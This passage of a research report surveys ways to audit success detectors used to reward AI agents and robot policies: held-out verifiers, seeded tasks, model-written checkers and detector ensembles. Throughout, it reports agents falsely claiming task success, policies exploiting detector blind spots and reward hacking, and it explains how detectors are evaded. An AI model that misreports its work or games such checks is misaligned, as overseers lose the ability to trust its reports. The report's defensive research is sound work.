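The main data came from tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of the database. Of 9,876 attempts by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed, and 616 of these were false successes, in which the agent claimed to have completed the task. Advani identified them by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully", and a human check of 200 failures matched the labels 91.5% of the time. A simple classifier then learned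 to separate false successes from real ones by counting words and pairs of words, which takes about a millisecond per attempt.

Five language models served as judges, with several different prompts. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. These are the shares of all false successes that each method found when it could send only some of the attempts to reviewers:

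| Share of attempts reviewed | Classifier | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of human review, but the two columns come from different mixtures of attempts. The classifier's recall and precision imply that about 7% of the attempts it was evaluated on were false successes, which matches the full data set, while the judge's imply about 45%. At 45%, even a perfect judge limited to flagging 10% of attempts would find at most 22% of the false successes. Applying the judge's error rates to the 7% mixture raises its recall at a 10% budget from 13% to about 16%. With this correction, the classifier still finds about 3 to 7 times as many false successes.

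New tasks are a bigger problem. The classifier's results in the table correspond to an AUROC of about .91, but it scored only .83 when no task appeared in both training and test data. That is still well above the best judge's .64, but the table probably reflects tasks the classifier had partly seen, whereas self-proposed tasks are new by definition. When a classifier trained on airline requests judged retail requests, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about .69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between .79 and .83.

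The results on the second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, do not show that judges miss false completions or that action sequences can separate false completions from real ones. A classifier that used only the sequence of actions reached an AUROC of .95, against .54 for the best judge, but every attempt in this comparison had failed. The classifier had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, while the judges had to assess whether the task was complete. A perfect judge would have marked every attempt incomplete and scored about .5.

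Better judges may also narrow the gap. The five models in the study are well behind the best models of late 2026, and each received a fairly short prompt. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier on GPT-5.2 that checks each criterion against the most relevant screenshots. They report false-positive rates of 1% to 8% on web tasks, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. Their verifier is much slower and more expensive than counting words, so it makes sense to run a cheap classifier on everything and a judge like theirs on what the classifier flags.

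The classifier shouldn't become part of the reward. When Advani had a model rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, the classifier changed its verdict on 10 of them, although the agents' actions were the same. A policy trained against it could learn to use whatever wording or actions the classifier fails to flag. Even when it is only used to choose which claims to check, the classifier mostly finds failures that resemble those in its training labels, so reviewers still need the random sample to find the rest.

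## Held-out verifiers with access to ground truth

A held-out verifier checks a success detector using evidence the detector does not have. If the detector judges a video of a drawer, the verifier can read the drawer's position from the simulator. A human reviewer or a second model watching the same video can miss the same failures as the detector. Comparing the verifier's and detector's judgments over many attempts gives the detector's precision without anyone having to watch the videos.

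A verifier is held out if it meets three conditions:

- It has evidence that the detector lacks.
- The policy never earns reward from its verdicts, and the verdicts never decide which attempts go into the training data.
- Developers don't use its results to choose checkpoints so often that the results become a target.

Using a verifier to choose checkpoints is the easiest way to bias its estimates by accident. If eight checkpoints all have a true precision of 80% and the verifier checks 100 claims from each, the best-looking one will on average appear to have a precision of about 86%, an effect known as the winner's curse. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study of reward hacking in a word game, retracts a result for this reason. One policy had met the study's criteria for reward hacking, but the result failed to replicate.

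Choosing a checkpoint on one set of tasks and scoring it on another keeps the selection from inflating the score. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose the best checkpoint of each run on 100 programming tasks and reported its score on 397 others.

### How SOLE-R1 separates reward from measurement

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to watch a robot's camera images and estimate its progress at each step. Policies that began with random actions then learned from these estimates alone, on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm. The researchers measured success separately, using simulator state or, on the real arm, external measurements. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to those signals during training.

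They repeated the experiment with other reward models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared each final policy's perceived success (the progress the reward model reported) with its true success. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward was probably too weak or noisy to learn from. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were exploits, whereas most failures with SOLE-R1 came from a weak signal. True success is low in both cases, so measuring it alone would not show whether the reward model needs to be stricter, to prevent exploits, or more informative, to strengthen the signal.

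The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand. Detecting a success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's.

An audit of a success detector would need to change two details of this comparison. Perceived success here is an average progress score, which doesn't give a precision, so an auditor would instead apply the detector's threshold and count verdicts. The detector and the verifier also need the same definition of a completed task. Schroeder and colleagues count an attempt as successful if it meets the condition at any moment, so a robot that lifts a can and immediately drops it passes. That is a reasonable definition of picking something up, but a detector that judges only the final frame will disagree with the verifier on such attempts without having made a mistake.

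### Where ground truth comes from

Simulator state is usually the easiest source of ground truth to use. It gives exact positions, contacts and joint angles, even for objects hidden from every camera. It is much less useful for tasks such as tidying a room, where someone first has to turn the goal into measurable conditions. Exact state also doesn't help if the code tests the wrong condition. For example, OMNI-EPIC's cleanup check tested only whether debris had touched the bin.

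After a computer task, a verifier can check files, databases and settings to determine whether a change persisted, whereas a screenshot may show edited text that the agent never saved. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, describes related errors by a vision-language judge. The judge accepted some failures when another window hid the program's real state, and rejected some successes that were no longer visible. Checking stored state can settle many of these cases, but it misses anything the program doesn't record and any side effect the check doesn't look for.

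The checking procedure can change the verifier's result. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) presents verifiers for 33 desktop applications. For applications where saving matters, the system tries to save the agent's work before running the checks, so an agent that forgot to save can still pass. The system also copies the verifier into the agent's virtual machine before the attempt starts. The applications include file managers and development environments, so an agent could in principle find and read the verifier. Installing the verifier after the attempt ends would be safer.

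Hidden tests are the usual source of ground truth for programming tasks. The agent can't see them, but they aren't held out, because they normally supply its reward. They establish that a program behaves correctly on the inputs they cover. Zhang and colleagues audited the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks made from real bug reports, and found many wrong patches that passed and many correct ones that failed. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26% were wrong and another 37% were undecided. The team counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models had labelled it incorrect and a script demonstrated the error.

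Tests can also reject correct fixes, and 55% of 2,001 tasks had at least one test that did. For example, one bug report asked for a warning without giving its text, but the test required the exact wording of the original fix. Among the original tasks used for training, such tests affected 74% of those the model never solved before training, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. An open-ended system that archives unsolved tasks as too hard could therefore be archiving tasks with faulty checks.

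On a real robot, ground truth has to come from extra sensors or physical measurements. Schroeder and colleagues used tape to mark how far a drawer had to open or close, and required a can to end up within 1 cm of a cube. Such measurements are precise, but each covers only one condition. Their robots also had a wrist force sensor, which the experiments didn't use. In a task where the arm had to touch a strawberry near a box and a can, that sensor could have detected contact but not identified which object the gripper had touched. Setting up a new measurement for every self-proposed task would also be impractical.

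### How model judges compare with state checks

Comparing a model judge with a state check is informative only if the state check is accurate. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested both against expert labels for 1,302 attempts by web agents. The benchmarks' rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, compared with 69.8% for the best of 12 model judges. But the rules identified only 55.9% of real successes, compared with 83.1% for that judge. A rule can miss a success when, for instance, the agent finds a valid product listing that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

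This complicates any study that uses rule-based checks as the truth. A perfect judge that accepted every real success in that data set would appear to have a precision of only 55.9%, because the rules would confirm only that share of the successes. Before using an official check as a held-out verifier, an auditor should therefore have people review some of the attempts it rejects as well as some it accepts.

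The judges in *AgentRewardBench* are now old, but more recent models still make many errors. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, compared two common methods on phone, desktop and scientific software, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. One was a model that judged the recorded attempt, and the other was a script that a model wrote to inspect the machine afterwards. Official checks served as the reference:

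| Benchmark | Model judge: precision | Model judge: recall | Written script: precision | Written script: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 79.3% | 69.7% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| OSWorld | 68.2% | 75.0% | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| ScienceBoard | 42.9% | 60.0% | 50.9% | 72.5% |

The scripts had much lower precision on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, mainly because the agents succeeded less often there. The published rates imply that about 24% of ScienceBoard attempts succeeded, compared with 44% on OSWorld. The scripts accepted a smaller share of failures on ScienceBoard (21.7%, compared with 25.9%). At OSWorld's success rate, their precision on ScienceBoard would have been about 73%.

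Sun and colleagues' verifier, VeriCUA, can inspect both the screen and the stored state, and it chooses each check according to what remains uncertain. It investigates the agent's claim to have finished but never counts that claim as evidence. It gives no verdict if it finds no failed requirement but can't settle all of them. Its precision was 90.6% on AndroidWorld and 80.3% on OSWorld, but it reached a decision on only 82% and 78% of attempts, respectively. An auditor can use a verifier like this to measure a success detector if people judge the undecided attempts. Leaving those attempts out would probably make the detector's precision look too high, because attempts that are hard to verify may also be the ones the detector wrongly accepts.

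### Seeding the task stream with known tasks

None of these verifiers exists ready-made for tasks the agent proposes itself. One solution is to mix in known tasks with exact checks and use them to estimate how the detector behaves on the self-proposed tasks.

The detector should supply the reward on seeded tasks, as it does on all the others, and the exact check should only record whether the detector was right. If the exact check supplied the reward there, the policy could learn to do the seeded tasks properly while exploiting the detector everywhere else, and the measured precision would be too high. The task setter should also reword the seeded tasks to resemble its own, without changing what they require.

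Precision on seeded tasks won't carry over to new ones if the policy succeeds at a different rate. The detector's true-positive and false-positive rates may carry over, and if they do, an auditor can apply the same correction as for reviewers' mistakes to the pass rate $P$ on the new tasks:

$$s = \frac{P - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times s}{P}$$

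where $s$ is the estimated success rate on the new tasks. Suppose the seeded tasks give the same rates as the first section's invented example, 90% and 10%. If the detector passes only 14% of attempts at the new tasks, the estimated success rate is 5%, and precision is only 32%.

When successes are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the true rate on the new tasks were 14%, every claimed completion could be false. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 400 seeded failures, the 95% interval for a false-positive rate of 10% runs from about 7% to 13%, so precision on the new tasks could be between about 9% and 53%. On hard tasks, the auditor still needs human spot checks to narrow that range.

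The rates carry over if the policy fails in similar ways on both sets of tasks and the detector has to make similar distinctions. Even closely related tasks may not meet these conditions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al.) tested judges on basic tasks from WorkArena and harder tasks from WorkArena++, which both use the same business software platform. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 94.6% on the basic tasks and 63.0% on the harder ones. Some of the drop may be due to agents succeeding less often on the harder tasks, but an auditor who had seeded a run only with basic tasks would have badly overestimated the judge's precision on the harder ones.

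New kinds of failure are harder to correct for. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted four kinds of defect in reports on computer networks. A hidden rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered reports and accepted all 6 clean ones. It succeeded because its rules covered exactly those four defects, and the paper warns that the checker would not recognize others. Seeded tasks have a similar limitation. Their checks and environments have already been tested, so they provide no information about self-proposed tasks with broken environments or impossible instructions.

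To test whether the rates carry over, an auditor can leave out one family of seeded tasks, predict the detector's precision on it from the other families, and compare the prediction with the precision measured by the exact checks. If the prediction fails for a known family, the auditor shouldn't trust similar predictions for unknown ones. An accurate prediction is weaker evidence that the rates carry over than a failed one is that they don't, because the known families may resemble each other more than they resemble the tasks the task setter generates.

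### Having a model write the checker

A model can also write a separate checker for each new task. The most encouraging evidence that this can work in a simulator comes from *SEES* (2026), a system that identifies the steps at which a household robot most often fails and trains the robot on them. For each step, GPT-5.6 Sol receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and documentation for the simulator's query functions, then writes a Python function that checks whether the step is complete.

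The researchers compared these functions with the official ones from RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. They ran both on the same 900 attempts, 50 for each of 18 tasks:

| Measure | Average over tasks |
|---|---|
| Agreement on individual states | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy on individual states | 98.2% |
| Share of successful states that the written functions accepted | 96.4% |
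| Agreement on the outcome of whole attempts | 95.9% |

Together, the second and third figures imply that the written functions accepted almost no unsuccessful states. The two versions agreed on the outcome of every attempt at 13 tasks, but differed on about 15% of attempts at the other five. Anyone using such functions as verifiers should therefore check agreement task by task.

These attempts came from an existing policy that hadn't trained against the written functions. SEES then uses the functions as the reward, and the agreement figures don't show how accurate the functions remained during that training. However, the official functions determined the final benchmark scores. After three rounds of training, one policy's success on 16 multi-step tasks excluded from training rose from 3.5% to 6.1%, so errors in the written functions alone can't explain the gain.

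The scripts that Sun and colleagues tested did much worse, with 51% to 78% precision. The RoboCasa365 tasks were single steps in a simulator with documented functions for checking conditions such as whether the robot is grasping an object. Sun and colleagues' scripts had to find evidence in ordinary software, and a weaker model wrote them. We can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered most. But self-proposed tasks that the simulator's query functions already cover are much better candidates for written checkers than tasks that require new measurements.

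*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, gives two examples of generated verifiers that accepted attempts they should have rejected. In a customer-service task, the verifier accepted an attempt because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database contained no record of an identity check. In a scientific programming task to locate damage on a plate, the verifier checked only the program's interface and accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. A better verifier placed damage at known points and checked whether the program found it.

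Wei and colleagues looked for such mistakes more systematically before using their verifiers. For each application, a strong agent attempted about 15 easy or moderately difficult tasks. A language model then judged each requirement separately, and the system compared its judgements with the verifier's. When the verifier seemed wrong, the system could change the checking code or its documentation, but not the recorded attempt or the task. It then repeated the check on the same final state.

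This can catch a check that looks in the wrong file or misinterprets an application's settings, but not an error that the language model also makes. Correcting a verifier until it agrees with a model judge also makes the two less independent, which matters if a similar model serves as the success detector. Auditors would do better to settle disagreements by inspecting the application directly or asking a person. The model that writes the verifier should also differ from the one that wrote the task's success function, since a shared misreading of the task would otherwise go unnoticed.

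### Checking only necessary conditions

For many tasks, code can prove that the policy failed but not that it succeeded. If the task is to put debris in a bin, every piece must end up within the bin's outline. A piece leaning against the outside fails this test, however convincing the video looks. A piece inside the outline may still be there for the wrong reason, so passing the test doesn't confirm that the policy completed the task.

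*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against rules, shows how to divide a requirement. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement. Code that tried to decide materiality would tend to clear any disclosure that mentioned a conflict. The paper recommends code for the deadline and a model judge for materiality. A held-out verifier can use only the code check and leave the rest undecided.

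Checking a necessary condition for success gives an upper bound on the detector's precision. If 7% of claimed completions fail the condition, precision is at most 93%. It may be far lower, because the condition usually catches only some of the false completions. If it catches a quarter of them, 28% of claimed completions are false and precision is 72%. To estimate the share it catches, the auditor needs a sample with full labels, from people or from seeded tasks.

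Failing a necessary condition is strong evidence that the task was not completed, so these checks can run on every claimed completion of a self-proposed task. They are especially useful for noticing changes. If the failure rate suddenly jumps in one family of tasks, the policy may have found an exploit there, even if the number of false completions that pass the check is unknown.

### What stricter tests changed in SWE-Gym

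Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding necessary conditions to the reward improves the policy. They turned confirmed errors in passing patches into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of 512 training tasks. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these tasks, three times with the new tests and three times without.

In a random sample of 300 passing patches from the runs without the new tests, 87 were confirmed false positives. The new tests caught 22 of them (25%), and about half of the 87 were on tasks that had no new tests. Precision was therefore at most 71%, compared with the limit of 93% based on the 22 failures alone. It could be as low as 32%, because both AI models labeled only 97 of the 300 patches "correct".

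On the 143 tasks, training reward was about 13 points lower with the new tests, almost entirely because the grading was stricter. Applying the new tests to patches from two of the runs trained without them lowered reward by about the same amount. Policies trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the policies from those two runs.

The training may have been too short to show an effect. Each run went through the tasks only two and a half times, with eight attempts per visit, so the policy made about 20 attempts at each task with new tests. The errors that the new tests catch also showed little sign of spreading. In the runs without the new tests, the share of passing patches on those tasks that would have failed them stayed at about 19% throughout.

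The scores on tasks held out from training couldn't show whether the stricter tests had reduced false positives. The average score changed by −0.1 points on one benchmark and +1.1 on the other, well within the variation between runs. But both benchmarks used their original tests, which accept some wrong patches, as the training reward did. A policy that replaced those patches with correct ones would get the same score. To find out whether false positives had fallen, the researchers would have needed to apply stricter tests, or their search for demonstrated errors, to the patches from the benchmark tasks.

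### Separate labels for measurement and repair

A label stops being useful for measuring a detector once someone has used it to repair that detector. Suppose an auditor finds 50 false completions, adds them to the detector's training data and then tests the detector on the same 50. The detector may reject them all and still accept similar attempts, so the test would show only that the repair worked on the known cases.

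Zhang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the passing patches for each task in half. They used one half to find and delete new tests that rejected patches without sufficient evidence that the patches were wrong. The 300 patches they analyzed came from the other half, and the new tests caught 25% of the confirmed false positives among them. Without the split, this result could have reflected how well they had fitted the tests to patches they had already seen.

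However, both halves contained patches for the same tasks, so the result applies to new attempts at known tasks. To test whether a repair works on newly invented tasks, an auditor should put each task, or each task family, entirely in one half. Otherwise the detector can learn a detail of one task from the repair labels and appear to have learned something general.

On LIBERO, another robot benchmark, *SEES* divided the 50 starting conditions for each task more finely: 20 for training, 5 in each of three rounds for deciding whether to accept the new policy, and 15 for the final evaluation. Using a new group of 5 in each round kept earlier decisions from influencing later ones. This protected the comparison between policies from overfitting to particular starting conditions, but it wouldn't have revealed an error in the success check, since changing the starting conditions doesn't change what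 the check accepts.

The simplest rule for a detector audit is to assign each task at random to measurement or repair before anyone labels an attempt at it. If reviewers find an especially interesting exploit in a measurement task, they can still use it for repair after recording the measurement. That task and its close variants must then stay in the repair set, and new tasks must replace them before the next measurement.

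## Detector ensembles and disagreement flags

Human reviews and held-out verifiers cover only a small share of the attempts in a training run, but extra success detectors can judge every attempt. Engineers can combine the detectors' verdicts into a stricter reward that requires the policy to satisfy several detectors at once. Or they can leave the reward unchanged and put a disagreement flag on any attempt that the detectors judge differently, so that someone reviews it. Both uses depend on the detectors making different mistakes.

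### Combining several scores into one reward

Let $r_i$ be the score from detector $i$, $k$ the number of detectors and $\bar r$ their average score. The table applies the common rules to two failed attempts, each scored from 0 to 1. One of three detectors recognizes the first failure (the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1), and none recognizes the second (all three score it 0.9).

| Rule | Reward | One detector recognizes the failure | None does |
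|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Median | middle score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus variance penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar r - \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$ | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Unanimity (threshold 0.5) | 1 if every $r_i \geq 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

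Under the minimum and unanimity rules, any single detector can reject an attempt. The variance penalty is much weaker, because the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty subtracts at most 0.125, and the first attempt would still pass a threshold of 0.5. None of these rules helps with the second attempt.

The scores also need a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that a reward model trained on pairwise preferences learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so all its scores for that prompt can be shifted by any constant. If the constant differs between models, the minimum and median across them are meaningless. They fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Detectors trained on labels for individual attempts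 don't have this problem, although one may still give higher scores than another.

### Three detectors with a shared blind spot

Suppose three detectors each accept 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three accept $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of successes and $0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$ of failures. Requiring all three to agree therefore cuts the false-positive rate by a factor of 400 and lowers recall by 17 percentage points.

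Now suppose that 2% of failures fall in a blind spot that all three share, such as an object leaning against the far side of a bin, where no camera can see it. Each detector still accepts 5% of failures overall, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But joint acceptance can't drop below 2%, which is 160 times the figure for independent errors. The precision columns below assume that 5% of attempts succeed:

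| Detectors that must accept | Successes accepted | Failures accepted: independent | Failures accepted: shared blind spot | Precision: independent | Precision: shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (single detector) | 90% | 5% | 5% | 49% | 49% |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 88% | 69% |
| All three | 73% | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 99.7% | 66% |

With the blind spot, requiring all three votes gives lower precision than requiring two. The third vote rejects a quarter of the real successes that two votes would accept, but it removes few additional failures because most of those left are in the blind spot.

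Training then moves the policy towards the blind spot, because almost no other failure earns a reward under unanimity. Suppose training doubles the success rate to 10% but also raises the blind spot from 2% to 20% of failures. Precision under unanimity falls from 66% to 29%, while the share of attempts on which the detectors disagree falls from 9.6% to 9.1%. An engineer watching disagreement would see a slight improvement, but agreement between detectors that share errors is not evidence that a verdict is correct.

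Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case for averaged scores. If $J$ detectors have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent detectors. With a correlation of 0.5, five detectors are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. In the example above, the blind spot gives a correlation of about 0.39 on failures, so the three detectors are also worth about 1.7.

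Averaging scores across an ensemble also limits how much selection can exploit the remaining detector errors. If the policy makes $K$ attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates true quality by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K / J_{\text{eff}}}$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one detector and $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent detectors. For 1,000 attempts, the bound is 3.7σ with one detector, 2.9σ with five detectors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.7σ with five independent detectors. The bound assumes that the errors have no heavy tails or constant bias, and it applies to choosing among attempts, not to training on them.

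Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If the true quality of some attempts rises by any amount and every detector's error on those attempts falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. The same scores therefore fit both a run full of real successes and a run full of failures that fool every detector, and only outside evidence can tell the two apart.

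Outside evidence can also mislead. If an auditor uses one stronger model as the reference, any random error in that model looks exactly like an error that all the detectors share. Using two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, avoids this.

Correlations between pairs of detectors are a poor substitute for counting joint errors. In the example, each pair jointly accepts 2.1% of failures, so all three could jointly accept anywhere from 0% to 2.1%. An auditor should have a held-out verifier label the current policy's attempts, then count the failures that every detector accepts.

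### Results with reward-model ensembles

Most ensemble experiments have used language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained five small proxy models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and in one version flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement.

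With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never started to fall when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance. When the scores were averaged, it fell only with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its members reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

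This design suited ensembles because the gold model both defined the truth and supplied the labels, so the only label errors were random flips. The five proxies therefore had no systematic labelling error to learn, whereas human labels based on one camera view could easily contain one.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on two tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

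Ensembles built from different pretraining runs performed better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both performed better than single models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Summaries still became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats, because every member of the ensemble rewarded these flaws.

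*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a result from an agent task, which is closer to success detection. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The reward came from a process reward model, which predicts after each action how likely the agent is to finish the task. After step 400, the true success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation tasks kept rising.

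To see whether an ensemble would reveal the problem, Choudhury trained several process reward models on different parts of the data. All of their scores rose during training, so the average score of any of these models would have looked like progress. He reports the rise in one sentence, without figures, and doesn't say whether the gap between the models widened, which might still have been a warning.

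The underlying failure still occurs. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained partly on a judge's scores for individual steps. After the 30th update, those scores kept rising while the reward for the finished edit fell. Phasing out the step scores between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. This fix requires a trustworthy reward for the finished task, which self-proposed tasks may not have.

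### Getting detectors that fail differently

The ensembles that need the least compute share nearly all their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared model and found less overoptimization than with a single reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another study found that ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Such ensembles can average out randomness in training but are unlikely to fix a mistake that comes from the shared model or its data.

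Splitting the training data between models didn't help Choudhury. His models presumably learned from attempts by the same policy, so each part of the data probably lacked the same failures that appeared later. Using different base models is better, but they can still make the same mistakes. In *CriticHack*, both Robometer and RoboReward-8B gave high scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, so requiring both to accept an attempt would probably have let most of those failures through.

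Giving detectors different evidence is more promising, because three models watching one camera all miss whatever it can't see. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence on a simulated two-armed robot that had to pass a cube between its arms or insert a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction to cause real failures, and kept 500 attempts per task that the robot's own check had marked as successful using only proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joints). According to the simulator state, 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had failed.

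One detector then looked at joint velocities over the whole attempt, and the other at the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. On 150 test attempts per task, they did as follows:

| Task | Evidence | False completions caught | Real completions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Camera image | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities | 65% | 81% |
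| Peg insertion | Camera image | 94% | 99% |

Dropping a cube changes the load on the arm, so it affects the joint readings much more than a peg resting beside its socket does.

The published rates imply that the peg test set contained 48 false completions and 102 real ones. The camera detector accepted 3 of the false completions and 101 of the real ones. Requiring the joint detector to accept each attempt too could remove at most those 3 false completions, and would reject at least 18 more real ones. A weak detector that uses different evidence is therefore more useful for flagging attempts than for vetoing them. How much it helps depends on whether the two detectors miss the same failures, which Bedi doesn't report.

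The joint-velocity results are also optimistic. The simulated sensors had no noise, and some differences between success and failure were around one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot to measure. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's motion partly revealed how far the peg had shifted. Adding force readings made no measurable difference. The study used one random seed, and no policy trained against either detector, so a policy might still learn to place the object where it only looks right to the camera.

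### Keeping some detectors out of the reward

If a unanimity rule requires every detector to approve an attempt before it counts as complete, disagreement between detectors can't flag false completions. The detectors can disagree only on attempts the rule has already rejected. Reviewing those attempts can show how many real successes the rule is losing.

Alternatively, one detector can supply the reward while the other two only flag its claims. In the example with the shared blind spot, the first detector reports about 45 real and 47 false completions from 1,000 attempts with 50 successes. At least one of the other two rejects about 37 of these claims. Of the flagged claims, 77% are false, compared with 51% of all claims, so checking them is a good use of human reviewers' time. But 19 false completions remain unflagged, all from the blind spot.

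A second detector that isn't used for training can also show when the policy starts exploiting the first. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data and used one for training the policy and the other for measurement. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two models shared the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated how much the policy was exploiting the first model.

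Penalizing disagreement in the reward makes disagreement less useful as a warning. In the noisy-label runs by Coste and colleagues, the variance between the five models grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Part of that difference arose because the policy exploited individual models less, as intended. But the penalty also teaches the policy to avoid attempts on which the models disagree, and it does not penalize failures that all of them score as successes.

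Evidence is mixed on whether flags find errors efficiently. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because all had the same pretrained base.

Detectors that look for reward hacking instead of success have produced a more encouraging result. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran six such detectors, each aimed at a different kind of exploit, on simulated games and control tasks. In a follow-up, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) reviewed 50 episodes on which only one or two of the six had fired. They judged 76% to be real exploits, many of them new or combinations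 of known types. Experts had found exploits in 21% of a separate labelled set. The sample is small, but disagreement flags seem more useful when the detectors look for different things.

### Comparing verdicts on altered copies of an attempt

One detector can also disagree with itself. Akter and colleagues call their version of this idea the Evaluator Stress Test. It alters an output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality, alters it in other ways that should, and compares how far the score drops. For text, the first kind of change might turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headers, and the second might paraphrase the content or extract the key points. With $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ as the average drops, the test computes

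$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It flags the output if $G$ is above a threshold, normally 0.6. The paper states that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but this fails when an alteration raises the score. One of its own examples has drops of 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of about 1.6. Anyone implementing the test needs a rule for such cases.

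For reinforcement learning, the paper proposes changing physics parameters, boundary conditions or sensor noise. If a high reward disappears when friction changes slightly, the policy was probably exploiting a bug in the simulator. The paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments.

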